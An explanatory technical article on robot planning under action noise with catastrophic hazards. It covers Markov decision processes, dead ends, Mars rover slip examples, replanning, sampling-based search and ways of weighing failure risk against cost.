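# Planning under action noise with catastrophic hazards: probabilistic and risk-sensitive decision-making for robots

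## The planning problem: noisy actions, a goal and states that cannot be undone

Planning under action noise is a field of robotics and artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions whose effects are partly random. A program called the planner uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to search for a way of reaching a goal while keeping some quantity low, usually time or energy. The task gets harder when some possible results are permanent. A robot can recover from a wrong turn but probably not from a fall off a cliff. Most work in the field uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical framework that came out of operations research in the 1950s.

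### Why actions miss their intended effect

Action noise is randomness in an action's outcome, given the true state of the world and the chosen action. Some of it comes from the environment. For example, a gust can push a drone a metre off its line even when every motor turns exactly as commanded. Often, though, it comes from the limits of the robot or its planner. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, point to robots that cannot execute an action with the required precision and to planners whose model of the domain is too poor to predict the result.

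Mars rovers provide well-documented cases. In autumn 2024 Perseverance, a rover operated by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), was climbing the wall of Jezero Crater over loose dust and sand. On several days it covered about half the distance it would have covered on a less slippery surface, and once it covered 20% of the planned route, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* (2024). The edges of its tracks were ragged, a sign that it had also slid sideways, according to JPL's *Tracks Tell Tale of Perseverance's Crater Rim Climb* (2024). When there is a drop beside the path, sliding sideways is more worrying than losing forward progress.

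The rover's drivers then tried driving backwards, zigzagging across the slope, and keeping close to the northern edge of the route. JPL reported that all three improved traction and that the northern edge helped most. The amount of noise therefore depends on where the robot is and what it does there, and a planner can exploit both. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, describes the "dynamic slip tables" that Perseverance's software uses to model expected slip.

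Actuators, the motors and joints that move a robot, fail too. Spirit, an earlier NASA rover, was stuck in sand in December 2009 with two unreliable wheels. The team commanded enough wheel rotation to drive 10 metres, but the rover moved about 2 millimetres forward and 4 millimetres down (NASA, *Spirit Finishes Pre-Winter Drives*, 2010). Three days later the team commanded all six wheels to turn, but one turned less than 2 degrees and another did not turn.

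### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot in a building, a state might be the robot's floor tile and battery charge, and an action might be "move one tile north". The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, moving north might have a 90% chance of reaching the tile to the north and a 5% chance of reaching each of the tiles on either side of it. The cost C(s, a) is what the action uses up, such as one minute.

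The "only" in that definition means that two robots in the same state face the same odds when they take the same action, however they got there. If a motor that overheated ten minutes ago is more likely to stall now, the model is wrong unless its state includes the motor's temperature.

Some states are goal states, where the task ends and costs stop. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot may reach. The robot needs a policy under action noise because, after the first slip, it is in a state that a fixed list of moves doesn't cover.

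Because the results are random, the same policy can cost 5 minutes today and 9 tomorrow. The usual yardstick is the expected cost J(s), the average total cost over many runs that start in state s. In the notation of Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, the lowest expected cost satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ]

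The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The cost from the current state is the cost of the next action plus the average cost from the states that action may lead to, and the best policy takes the action that minimizes this total. J appears on both sides of the equation, so each state's value depends on the values of the states that can follow it.

Koenig and Simmons describe a gripper that takes one minute to move a block and drops it onto the table 90% of the time. If the robot has one block on the table left to stack, a failure puts it back where it started, one minute later. The expected time to finish is therefore J = 1 + 0.9 · J, which gives J = 10 minutes. If the robot also had a firmer grip, an option not in their paper, that took three minutes and held half the time, using it would give J = 3 + 0.5 · J, or 6 minutes. The firmer grip would then give the minimum in the Bellman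 equation.

The gripper is about as noisy as an actuator can be, but the robot can try again after every failure. The policy's goal probability, the probability that it ever reaches the goal, is 1, so the noise only delays the robot.

### Hazard states and dead ends

A hazard state is a state that someone has classed as a catastrophe, such as a fall or a collision. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, so whether a state is a dead end depends only on the transition probabilities and the goal. Hazard states are often dead ends, but not always. A delivery robot that has knocked a person over is in a hazard state, but it may still be able to complete its delivery. A robot with a flat battery in a locked storeroom is in a dead end, but few people would call that a catastrophe.

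The Mars rover Spirit provides a practical example of a dead end. In spring 2009 it was heading for a mound called Von Braun when its wheels broke through a dark surface layer into soft soil, at a site called Troy in JPL's *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871*. The team ran experiments with a test rover in a sandbox and then tried for about two months to drive Spirit out. On 26 January 2010 NASA declared it a stationary science platform. Troy had been a dead end for the goal of reaching Von Braun, though it took most of a year to accept that. Spirit could still serve other goals, and one of the experiments that followed, a radio study of wobbles in Mars's rotation, needed a rover that stood still.

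Kolobov and colleagues point out that the dead ends are not listed in the problem, so the planner has to identify them as it plans. Classical methods for goal-directed MDPs avoid this difficulty by assuming that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. That assumption excludes problems such as a rover on Mars or a robot near a staircase, and without it the expected cost of every policy can be infinite.

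### Three routes to one goal

Consider a robot that has to cross a hillside, with three routes to choose from. The figures are invented and kept simple.

| Route | Time | Chance of a fall | Goal probability | Crossings until a fall is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 4 minutes | 8% | 92% | 9 |
| Bank | 11 minutes | 2% | 98% | 35 |
| Road | 12 minutes | 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 |

A fall is both a hazard state and a dead end, and it ends the mission. The route's full time is counted whether or not the robot falls, so a robot that falls in its first minute on the ledge is still recorded as taking 4 minutes. This convention is slightly artificial, but it keeps a route's time separate from its danger, so any weight on the danger has to come from the criterion that compares the routes.

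No route is both faster and safer than another. The bank route takes 7 minutes longer than the ledge and lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. The road takes only one minute longer than the bank and lowers the risk by a further 1.9 points. A planner that applied the Bellman equation to time alone would compare 4, 11 and 12 minutes and send the robot along the ledge, because those times don't account for the fall.

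### How small risks compound

The ledge's 8% does not come from one dangerous moment. Suppose that the crossing takes four steps, and that on each step the robot has a 2.06% chance of slipping over the edge. To arrive, it has to get through every one of them. Its chance of still being on the ledge is 97.94% after the first step, 95.92% after the second, 93.95% after the third and 92.01% after the fourth, which leaves a 7.99% chance of a fall. In general, n attempts with a chance p of failure each give

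chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Adding up the four chances gives 8.24%, which is slightly too high because the sum double-counts cases in which two of the steps would have gone wrong. The error is negligible for a few small risks but matters over many steps. At 0.1% per crossing, the risks of 1,000 crossings by road add up to 100%, a certain fall, while the formula gives 63%. The average is one fall per 1,000 crossings, but 37% of such series contain no falls and some contain two or three.

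A robot that makes three crossings a day makes 1,000 in less than a year, so a "99.9% safe" rating that is fair for a single crossing poorly describes the robot's safety over its working life. Anyone who states a failure probability has to specify whether it covers a step, a crossing or the robot's whole working life.

Repetition is also the standard argument for judging a gamble by its average. Koenig and Simmons note that an agent that can enter the same lottery many times, and cares only about its final wealth, can judge the lottery by its expected result whatever its attitude to risk. A fall weakens this argument for a single robot because it ends the series. The argument is stronger for the owner of a large fleet who can replace each lost robot, at least as long as a falling robot won't injure anyone.

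The formula also requires the risks to be independent. In an MDP they are, given the state, but on a real ledge one cause may produce several slips. If ice covered the whole ledge on about one day in 49 and made every step fatal, and the ledge were safe on all other days, each step would still carry a 2.06% risk when averaged over days. But the chance of falling during a whole crossing would also be 2.06%, because the dangerous steps would all occur on the same days. As with the overheated motor, the solution is to include the ice in the state, which lets the robot wait for a thaw.

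### Noise in the action, in the sensors and in the model

Action noise, such as a wheel slipping at random, would remain even if the robot had perfect sensors and an exactly correct model. It is a different problem from sensing noise, which leaves the robot unsure which state it is in, as when there is ice it cannot see.

Sensing noise probably caused the accident on the last flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity. Its navigation system tracked visual features on the ground with a downward-looking camera. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* reports that, in the investigators' most likely scenario, the surface had too little texture for the system to work with. According to CBS News, the helicopter could not determine its horizontal velocity over almost featureless sand and touched down while moving sideways too fast. On that account, the accident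 began with a bad estimate of the state rather than with how the rotors carried out their commands.

Planners model sensing noise with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot has only a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and the policy gives an action for each belief. The policy can include actions that only gather information, such as stopping to take another picture before the next step. Problems of realistic size are often too hard to solve exactly, which is one reason so much work on risk assumes that the robot can observe its state.

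The third possibility is a wrong model. Koenig and Simmons assume that all parameters are completely known and do not change over time, as does most of the basic theory. Suppose the true chance of a slip on the ledge is 4% per step. The planner still computes an 8% chance of a fall when the real chance is 15%, and the calculation does not reveal the error. Only data from the ledge, or a planner that allows for errors of this size, would help.

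A real accident can fit more than one of these categories, depending on how the planner models the ground. The sand under Spirit's wheels was hidden beneath a crust. This would have been partial observability for a planner that gave some probability to hidden sand, a wrong model for one that assumed all crusts were firm ground, and action noise for one that assigned all crusted ground an average rate of sinking. The modeller's choice among these descriptions matters because a better look at the ground can show where the sand is but cannot reduce slip that is inherently random.

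### What should the robot optimise?

Even with perfect sensing and a correct model, the three routes leave open a question that the Bellman equation cannot settle, because someone must first specify a cost. For problems in which every policy carries some risk, Kolobov and colleagues ask whether the planner should minimize the expected cost of reaching the goal, even if it fails more often, or reduce the risk of failure above all else. Researchers have proposed several families of answers.

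- A failure penalty (D) is a finite cost for a fall, in the same units as the other costs, and the planner minimises the expected total.
- Goal-probability maximisation puts the chance of arriving first and uses cost only to choose among policies that are equally likely to succeed.
- A chance constraint admits only policies whose probability of failure over the whole task stays at or below a risk bound (Δ), and the planner takes the cheapest of them.
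- For robots that move continuously, planners often turn such a bound into a safety margin around obstacles.
- A risk measure turns the whole distribution of costs into one number for comparing plans; conditional value at risk (CVaR), for instance, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.
- Expected utility, the approach that Koenig and Simmons favour, rescales total costs to express an attitude to risk and then averages.
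- Robust planning prepares for the worst transition probabilities in an ambiguity set, the set that the planner treats as possible.
- Safe learning limits the danger while the robot is still finding out what its actions do.
- A shield is a run-time component that blocks or replaces actions it judges too likely to lead to a hazard.

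## How a planner accounts for slips before they happen

The Bellman equation accounts for slips, and value iteration is the standard way to solve it. The planner starts with a guess for the value of every state, applies the equation to each state, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

The usual teaching example is a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It has four columns and three rows, with a wall in one cell. The robot starts in the bottom left corner. The top right cell is an exit with a reward of +1, and the cell below it is an exit with a reward of −1, which represents the hazard. The robot moves in the direction it intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it runs into a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. Each step has a reward of −0.04. The planner maximises the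 expected total reward, but otherwise the Bellman equation is the one given earlier.

### One backup by hand

Applying the equation once to one state is called a backup. One example state is the cell (3, 2), in the third column and second row from the bottom. It has the −1 exit on its right, the wall on its left, and (3, 3), which is next to the +1 exit, above it.

All values start at 0 except those of the exits. In the first sweep, moving up from (3, 2) has an expected value of −0.14, because the step subtracts 0.04 and the 10% chance of slipping right into the −1 exit subtracts another 0.1. Steering left into the wall has a value of −0.04, because the robot can then slip up or down but never right. After one sweep, the best action at (3, 2) is therefore to steer into the wall. The same sweep raises the value of (3, 3) to 0.8 × 1 − 0.04 = 0.76.

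In the second sweep the planner can use that 0.76:

- up: 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.1 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.04 = 0.464
- left: 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.1 × (−0.04) − 0.04 = 0
- down: 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.04 = −0.176
- right: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.1 × (−0.04) − 0.04 = −0.768

Moving up is now best, in spite of the slip. The influence of the +1 exit spreads by one cell per sweep, so it takes five sweeps to reach the start. The values eventually settle at these figures:

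| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | 0.705 (start) | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

From (3, 1), in the bottom row, the robot could reach the +1 exit in three moves by going up past the hazard. The best policy instead sends it left on a seven-move detour around the wall, because the values used to choose each move already include the probability of a slip.

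Many planners also discount the future. A worked example on the same grid (Rose-Hulman, 2020) multiplies the value of the next state by 0.9 at every step. This is mathematically convenient, but it also reduces the weight of distant disasters, so one that is 22 steps away counts for about a tenth of its full size. The figures here use no discount.

### How the cost of a step changes the policy

With a step reward of −0.04, moving up from (3, 2) has an expected value of 0.660, compared with 0.641 for pushing against the wall, so a step reward slightly closer to zero might reverse the choice. In an exercise from the University of Trieste's *HW3 MDPs*, students must find every step reward at which the best policy changes. The hint is that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward, so each threshold is where the lines for two policies cross.

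From (3, 2), a robot that moves up reaches an exit after 2.33 steps on average, but 12.3% of the time it is the −1 exit. With a step cost of c, the value of moving up is 0.753 − 2.33c. A robot that pushes against the wall until it slips free takes 11.34 steps on average and never ends up in the −1 exit, so the value of pushing is 1 − 11.34c. The two values are equal when c is 0.027. The same calculation for the other cells gives the rest of the table.

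| Step cost | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.022 | Steers into a wall or edge in both cells beside the −1 exit, so that no slip can reach it |
| 0.022 to 0.027 | Accepts a possible slip in the cell below the −1 exit, but still pushes against the wall in (3, 2) |
| 0.027 to 0.045 | Moves up from (3, 2), but takes the detour from (3, 1) |
| 0.045 to 0.085 | Takes the short way past the hazard from (3, 1) |
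| 0.085 to 0.453 | Takes the short way from (2, 1) as well |
| 0.453 to 0.731 | Walks into the −1 exit on purpose from the cell below it |
| 0.731 to 1.650 | Heads for the short way from the start |
| Above 1.650 | Walks into the −1 exit from (3, 2), although the +1 exit is two moves away |

The odds of slipping are the same in every row, but the penalty per step varies relative to the gap of 2 between the exit rewards, which acts as a failure penalty. At the two ends of the table, the best policy looks absurd. The robot pushes against a wall for 11 steps when the step penalty is almost zero, and runs into the hazard when the step penalty exceeds 1.65. If a real robot did either, the first thing to check would be whether the step penalty and exit rewards reflect what its owner wants.

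### Assuming success and replanning

Value iteration visits every state in every sweep. This is practical with nine cells, but a model that describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. A method that needs much less computation is to plan as if actions had no random effects, follow the plan, and plan again whenever something unexpected happens.

FF-Replan is the best-known program of this kind. It turns the noisy problem into a deterministic one (determinisation) and passes the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without noise. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two versions. One keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as if the robot could choose which one it got.

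The version of FF-Replan that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. The result surprised people because most other entrants used methods designed for MDPs. Each planner had 15 minutes to complete up to 30 trials of each problem. On one of the largest block-stacking problems, FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 trials, and the only other entrants to succeed in any had control knowledge supplied by people or had learned from the domain beforehand. Dropping a block in this domain wastes only a little time, and the intended result is always the most likely one, so plans based on the simplified model still lead towards the goal.

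FF-Replan's results were much worse where mistakes were permanent. In one problem, a car that got a flat tyre without a spare was stranded. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while two other entrants managed more than half. Each move carried a 15% chance of a flat and the shortest route took nine moves, so a car that ignored the spares would arrive with probability 0.85⁹, or 23%, almost exactly FF-Replan's score. Reasoning about probabilities does not help much, though, if the planner can't finish the calculation. In another problem, where blocks could explode and destroy the table, FF-Replan succeeded in only 3 of 30 trials, but every other entrant failed in all 30.

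Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the 2006 competition's problems, and it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. They cautioned that most of the problems required little reasoning about probability and that the exploding-blocks problems were considerably easier than in 2004. They also thought the replanner had simply been lucky in some of the tyre problems.

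### When replanning is enough

A robot that keeps replanning eventually reaches the goal if every slip leaves it somewhere from which it can still get there, and if its simplified model keeps the outcomes it needs to do so, because each new plan then has some chance of running to its end without an unexpected outcome. If either condition fails, the robot may never arrive. In a 2004 travel problem, for example, each journey needed a "complete" action that rarely worked and had to be repeated. The version of FF-Replan that kept only each action's most likely outcome left the rare success out of its model and failed every trial, while the version that kept all outcomes succeeded every time.

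A plan that eventually reaches the goal may still have a high expected cost. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, tested simplified models on three simulated racetracks where the car sometimes failed to accelerate as intended. Modeling only one outcome per action, even the best choice of outcome, raised the expected cost above the optimum by 9% on the small track and 49% on the large one. Keeping two outcomes per action, with probabilities, limited the increase to 5–12%. Letting the planner choose freely among all outcomes more than doubled the cost. Such a planner may never accelerate, because it can assume that an improbable skid will carry the car in the right direction.

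Dead ends cause the more serious failures. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) analysed the problems that a replanner handles badly and called them "probabilistically interesting". According to the informal summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem has more than one path to the goal, and the robot's choice of action affects which path it takes. It also has a dead end that one action makes more likely than another, though either action could still lead to the goal. If every route carried the same unavoidable risk, planning ahead could not reduce it, so a replanner would lose nothing by ignoring it.

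Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder put back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it, and so does one that keeps all outcomes and looks for the shortest plan. The hillside robot would make the same mistake. A step along the ledge succeeds 97.94% of the time, so determinisation turns the ledge into a safe four-minute walk, and the robot cannot recover from a fall by replanning.

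One fix is to set each outcome's cost to the negative logarithm of its probability, so that less likely outcomes have higher costs. The climb then has a cost of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of zero, so the planner calls for help. This works for the roof, but according to the summary, it gives suboptimal results on many other problems. On the hillside, the planner would choose the road however long it took, because the cost no longer includes time.

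### The triangle tireworld

Little and Thiébaux also devised the triangle tireworld, in which a car drives between locations on a triangular road map and may get a flat at each one. Only some locations have spares, so the car should take a longer route along which it can always change a tyre. Pineda and Zilberstein tried two deterministic models on ten such problems, with 50 trials each. When the planner assumed that no tyre ever went flat, the car arrived in 30 trials on the first problem, 10 on the second, 4 on the third and none from the fourth onwards. When it assumed that every move caused a flat, the car arrived in all 50 trials on each of the first nine problems. On the tenth, the car arrived in 28 trials, and the rest failed only because the planner ran out of time.

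So a false model can lead to the right plan if its errors favor that plan. But a planner should not always assume the worst. Pineda and Zilberstein note that the same pessimism would do badly on the racetrack, and they found no rule of thumb for picking the outcome to keep.

Their own method lies between determinisation and the full MDP. The planner uses the true probabilities until a set number of exceptions, such as slips or flats, has occurred along a path. Beyond that number it assumes no more will happen, and it replans if one does. On the hillside ledge, allowing for one exception is enough to recover the full 8%, because the first fall ends the mission. For a car with one spare, a planner would have to allow for two flats to account for the car being stranded.

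Replanners are still attractive because they are fast. Schmalz's *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* describes current replanners as very efficient but unable to guarantee that their solutions lead to the goal with certainty. It proposes CoGNeRe, a planner that uses techniques from operations research to restore guarantees.

### Searching only where the robot might go

A planner can also keep the true probabilities and save effort by ignoring states that don't matter. Heuristic search starts from the robot's current state and uses an optimistic estimate of whatever the planner is minimizing, such as remaining travel time. If a detour would take at least 20 minutes even with perfect luck, and the planner has already found a policy that averages 15 minutes, it doesn't need to examine the detour.

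LAO*, a widely used algorithm of this type, builds a partial policy outwards from the start. It repeatedly finds unexamined states that this policy could reach, adds them, and runs Bellman backups over the states that lead to them. The search ends when the best policy leads to no unexamined states and the values have settled. From the robot's starting point, the resulting policy is as good as value iteration's. The search includes states that the robot can reach only by accident. Pineda and Zilberstein point out that the running time of LAO* depends heavily on how many such states there are, so the amount of computation it saves also depends on that number.

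Online tree search narrows the problem further. The planner looks some number of steps ahead from the present state, picks one action for the robot to carry out, and starts again from wherever the robot ends up. Yoon and colleagues tried a basic form of this to improve FF-Replan. They simulated each available action many times, used FF-Replan to complete each run, and compared the average results. One step of proper lookahead significantly improved the success rate on the 2006 exploding blocks.

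The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. With four actions and three possible results for each, there are about 62 billion different ten-step futures. *DESPOT* (2016) presents a planner of the same name that reduces this number by sampling. It works for POMDPs, where the robot is unsure of its state. The planner draws a fixed number K of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines in advance how every later action will turn out. The search tree branches on every action but includes only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With 500 scenarios, the example has at most 524 million futures instead of 62 billion.

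The planner rarely builds even that many. According to *HyP-DESPOT* (2018), it keeps an upper and a lower bound on each node's value, follows the most promising branch down to a leaf, and expands that leaf. It repeats this until the two bounds at the root are close enough or time runs out. An autonomous vehicle needs the time limit because it has to act whether or not the search is complete.

### Rare disasters that the sample leaves out

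Like determinisation, sampling can still miss rare hazards. The road across the hillside has a 0.1% chance of a fall. If a planner draws 500 independent scenarios for it, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of them contains a fall, in which case the planner estimates the risk as zero. There is a 30% chance that exactly one contains a fall, which gives an estimate of 0.2%, twice the true risk. No set of 500 equally weighted scenarios can give the correct estimate of 0.1%.

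At the top of the tree this affects only rare events, and 500 scenarios would almost never miss the ledge's 8%. Deeper down, each branch gets fewer scenarios. If each step has three equally likely results, then after four steps the 500 scenarios are divided among 81 branches, with about six in each. The chance that six scenarios all miss an 8% hazard is also 61%. A fairly common danger a few steps ahead can disappear from part of the tree. It may reappear when the robot gets closer and the planner samples again, but by then the robot may already have committed itself to the ledge.

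Drawing more scenarios reduces the error only slowly. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the typical relative error as about 1/√(mp), where m is the number of samples and p is the probability of the event. For the road, 500 samples give an error of about 140% of the risk. Reducing it to 10% would take 100,000 samples, which is a lot for a planner that has to choose its next action within a second.

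Importance sampling gets more information from the same number of samples. The planner draws dangerous outcomes more often than they really occur, then corrects by weighting each sample by its true probability divided by the probability used to draw it. Suppose the planner draws a fall on the road 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. Each fall gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and each safe crossing a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. About 50 of 500 samples will be falls, which together count as half a fall in 500 crossings, or 0.1%. The relative error of this estimate drops to about 13%, which ordinary sampling would need roughly 55,000 samples to match.

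Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added importance sampling to DESPOT to create IS-DESPOT. They report that this improves performance when a task includes critical but rare events. The planner corrects for oversampling these events during the search, so a rare crash can influence its next action without being treated as common.

Deciding what to oversample is difficult. In the road example, someone already knew to look for falls. The weighted estimate is right on average as long as every outcome that can happen has some chance of being drawn, but poorly chosen sampling probabilities can make it noisier than ordinary sampling. If the planner drew falls less than 0.1% of the time, it would usually draw none, and the occasional fall would carry a very large weight. Reweighting also cannot recover a hazard that has zero probability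 in the model.

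## Charging for failure, and putting the chance of success first

Once a hazard is in the model with roughly the right probability, the planner still needs a measure of how bad it is. The simplest is a failure penalty D. A route that takes t minutes and has a probability p of a fall then has an expected cost of t + p · D.

### What a penalty chooses on the hillside

| Penalty D | Ledge: 4 + 0.08D | Bank: 11 + 0.02D | Road: 12 + 0.001D | Cheapest |
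|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 12.02 | Ledge |
| 60 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 12.06 | Ledge |
| 110 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 12.11 | Road |
| 1,000 | 84 | 31 | 13 | Road |

The ledge and the road have equal totals when 4 + 0.08D = 12 + 0.001D, which gives D = 8/0.079, or about 101 minutes. The planner takes the ledge when D is below that and the road when D is above it. It never takes the bank, because the bank beats the road only if D is under 53 minutes (1/0.019) and beats the ledge only if D is over 117 minutes (7/0.06).

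A robot that randomly took the ledge on 24% of its crossings and the road on the rest would fall on 2% of crossings, the same as on the bank, but would average 10.1 minutes instead of 11. A planner that minimises a weighted sum of time and risk can't prefer the bank to that mixture, so either the ledge or the road always has a lower sum than the bank. An owner who wants a 2% risk without the robot choosing at random therefore can't get it to take the bank by adjusting D.

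Near the threshold of 101 minutes, a small disagreement about the penalty D has a large effect. Raising D from 95 to 108 minutes cuts the chance of a fall by a factor of 80. But most real penalties are probably far from the threshold. If replacing the robot takes three weeks, D is about 30,000 minutes, and the owner could misestimate it by a factor of 100 and still choose the road.

### Why dead ends break the usual theory

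Dead ends violate the classical assumption that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. An MDP is called a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) if it satisfies this assumption and any policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite expected cost. If a robot lying at the foot of the ledge incurs a cost of one minute per step, its expected cost J must satisfy J = 1 + J, which has no finite solution. Value iteration adds a minute in every sweep and never converges. Even a 0.1% chance of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite, so the ledge, the bank and the road all have an infinite expected cost, and the planner cannot rank them.

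If cost stops accumulating when the robot falls, the expected cost stays finite, but a policy that will probably fail can then have the lowest expected cost. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example in which staying in a dead end has zero cost. Two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95, at expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. Another policy collects a reward of 1 on its first move and reaches the goal with probability 0.05. Its expected cost is −0.9, so a planner that minimises expected cost picks it. If each step in the dead end has a cost of 1 instead, the expected costs become infinite again.

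Discounting also makes the total time for a dead end finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dead end that adds one minute per step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 minutes. In effect, the discount factor sets a ten-minute penalty for failure without anyone having chosen it.

### Dead ends that the robot can avoid

Kolobov and colleagues sort problems with dead ends into three classes. In the mildest, the planner knows the starting state, and some policy is certain to reach the goal from there. The triangle tireworld belongs to this class because it has a longer but safe route. Expected cost is still a sensible criterion here, since it is infinite for exactly those policies that might strand the car, which rules them out.

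Ordinary value iteration still fails, because it also updates dead ends that a good policy would avoid, and their values grow forever. To stop, the program would have to detect that a value is growing without bound, and Kolobov and colleagues knew of no general way to do that. Heuristic search works better because it updates only the states that its current policy can reach. A dead end's cost rises with each update until the policy leading there is rated worse than the alternatives, and the search then abandons that policy. Some algorithms, including LAO*, need a small change so that they don't keep updating a dead end while waiting for its value to converge.

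### Paying to give up

In the other two classes, every policy carries some risk. To motivate a finite penalty, Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have an expensive ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, but at great expense. An airline is much cheaper, but they might miss the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so they should take the airline.

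The obvious rule is that the agent pays D when it enters a dead end and the task stops. This has an odd consequence. Take a state with a single action that costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The cost of that state is

J = ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and the state has an expected cost of 100.01. The dead end costs only 100, so it looks better than a state from which the agent could still succeed. Kolobov and colleagues add that raising D doesn't help, but this is because they tie the cost of the action to D. If the action cost 1.01 whatever the penalty, then at D = 200 the state would have an expected cost of 199.01, less than the dead end. At D = 100, the state looks worse only because the rule forces the agent to try an action that costs 1.01 when a 1% chance of avoiding the penalty saves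 just 1.00 on average.

Their remedy is to let the agent pay D and stop in any state. This changes the Bellman equation to

J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ] }

No state can now cost more than D. Mathematically, giving up is an extra action that leads to the goal with certainty at a cost of D. Every state therefore has a sure way to reach the goal, so the problem is an ordinary SSP that standard algorithms can solve. The planner doesn't need a list of dead ends, because their values rise to D and stop there.

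For a robot, this rule's weakness is that it assigns the same cost to parking safely as to falling. Suppose that an undelivered parcel costs the owner 60 minutes, a fall costs 10,000, and the road is closed. The bank then has an expected cost of 11 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 211 minutes and the ledge is worse, so the robot should stay at home. With D = 60, it instead takes the ledge, at an expected cost of 8.8 minutes. With D = 10,000, it takes the bank, because staying at home would cost 10,000. Any single penalty high enough to send the robot out when the road is open will also send it out when the road is closed. The equation can handle this case if the modeller adds the damage from a fall to the cost of the action that risks it and keeps D for the abandoned errand.

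### The chance of success first

For the third class, Kolobov and colleagues consider climbers planning an ascent of Everest, who may regard the penalty for dying as infinite. With D = ∞, every policy that could fail has an infinite expected cost, so the planner instead compares policies by their goal probability and the expected cost of the runs that reach the goal. It chooses the policy with the higher goal probability and considers cost only if the probabilities are exactly equal, which is called a lexicographic order. In the hillside example, this rule selects the road, which has a goal probability of 99.9%, however long the road takes.

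Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same criterion in the same year and proved that both numbers are finite for any fixed policy, even when the ordinary expected cost diverges. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) studies a version in which the cost is the path length.

The planner can compute the best policy in two stages. It first finds the highest goal probability P*(s) for every state, which is 1 at a goal and elsewhere satisfies

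P*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′)

It then discards the dead ends, where P* is 0, and every action that does not attain the maximum. Nothing useful is lost, because a policy that takes a lesser action in any state it can reach has a lower goal probability overall. In the second stage the planner minimises cost using the actions that are left, but with different transition probabilities:

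T*(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) / P*(s)

These are the probabilities among runs that eventually succeed. Suppose an action leads half the time to firm ground, from which the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and half the time to loose ground, from which it does so with probability 0.3. The goal probability before the action is 0.6. Of the successful runs, 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 75% crossed firm ground. If the rest of the journey takes 10 minutes over firm ground and 30 over loose, the second stage uses an average of 15 minutes, rather than the 20 given by the original probabilities. The altered problem has no dead ends, so it is an ordinary SSP.

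### How a robot can wait forever

The first stage can stop at a wrong answer. Suppose the hillside robot can also wait at the start, and the planner begins with an optimistic guess of 1 for the starting state's value. Waiting returns the robot to that state, so waiting also has a value of 1, while taking the road has a value of 0.999. The maximum matches the initial guess, so the iteration stops with a policy that waits forever. This happens because the goal-probability equation has no penalty for waiting. In the cost equation, every minute of waiting would add to the cost until the road looked better.

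Kolobov and colleagues deal with this by checking every fixed point, meaning every set of values that the iteration leaves unchanged. The program builds a graph of all the actions that currently look best, finds any loops in which the robot could stay without reaching the goal, removes them, and resumes the iteration. In the example it would remove waiting, and the value would fall to 0.999. Starting from a guess of zero also avoids the false answer, but heuristic search needs an optimistic first guess. Even with the correct value, waiting ties with the road, because the robot can always take the road later. The second stage breaks the tie in favor of the road, since waiting takes time.

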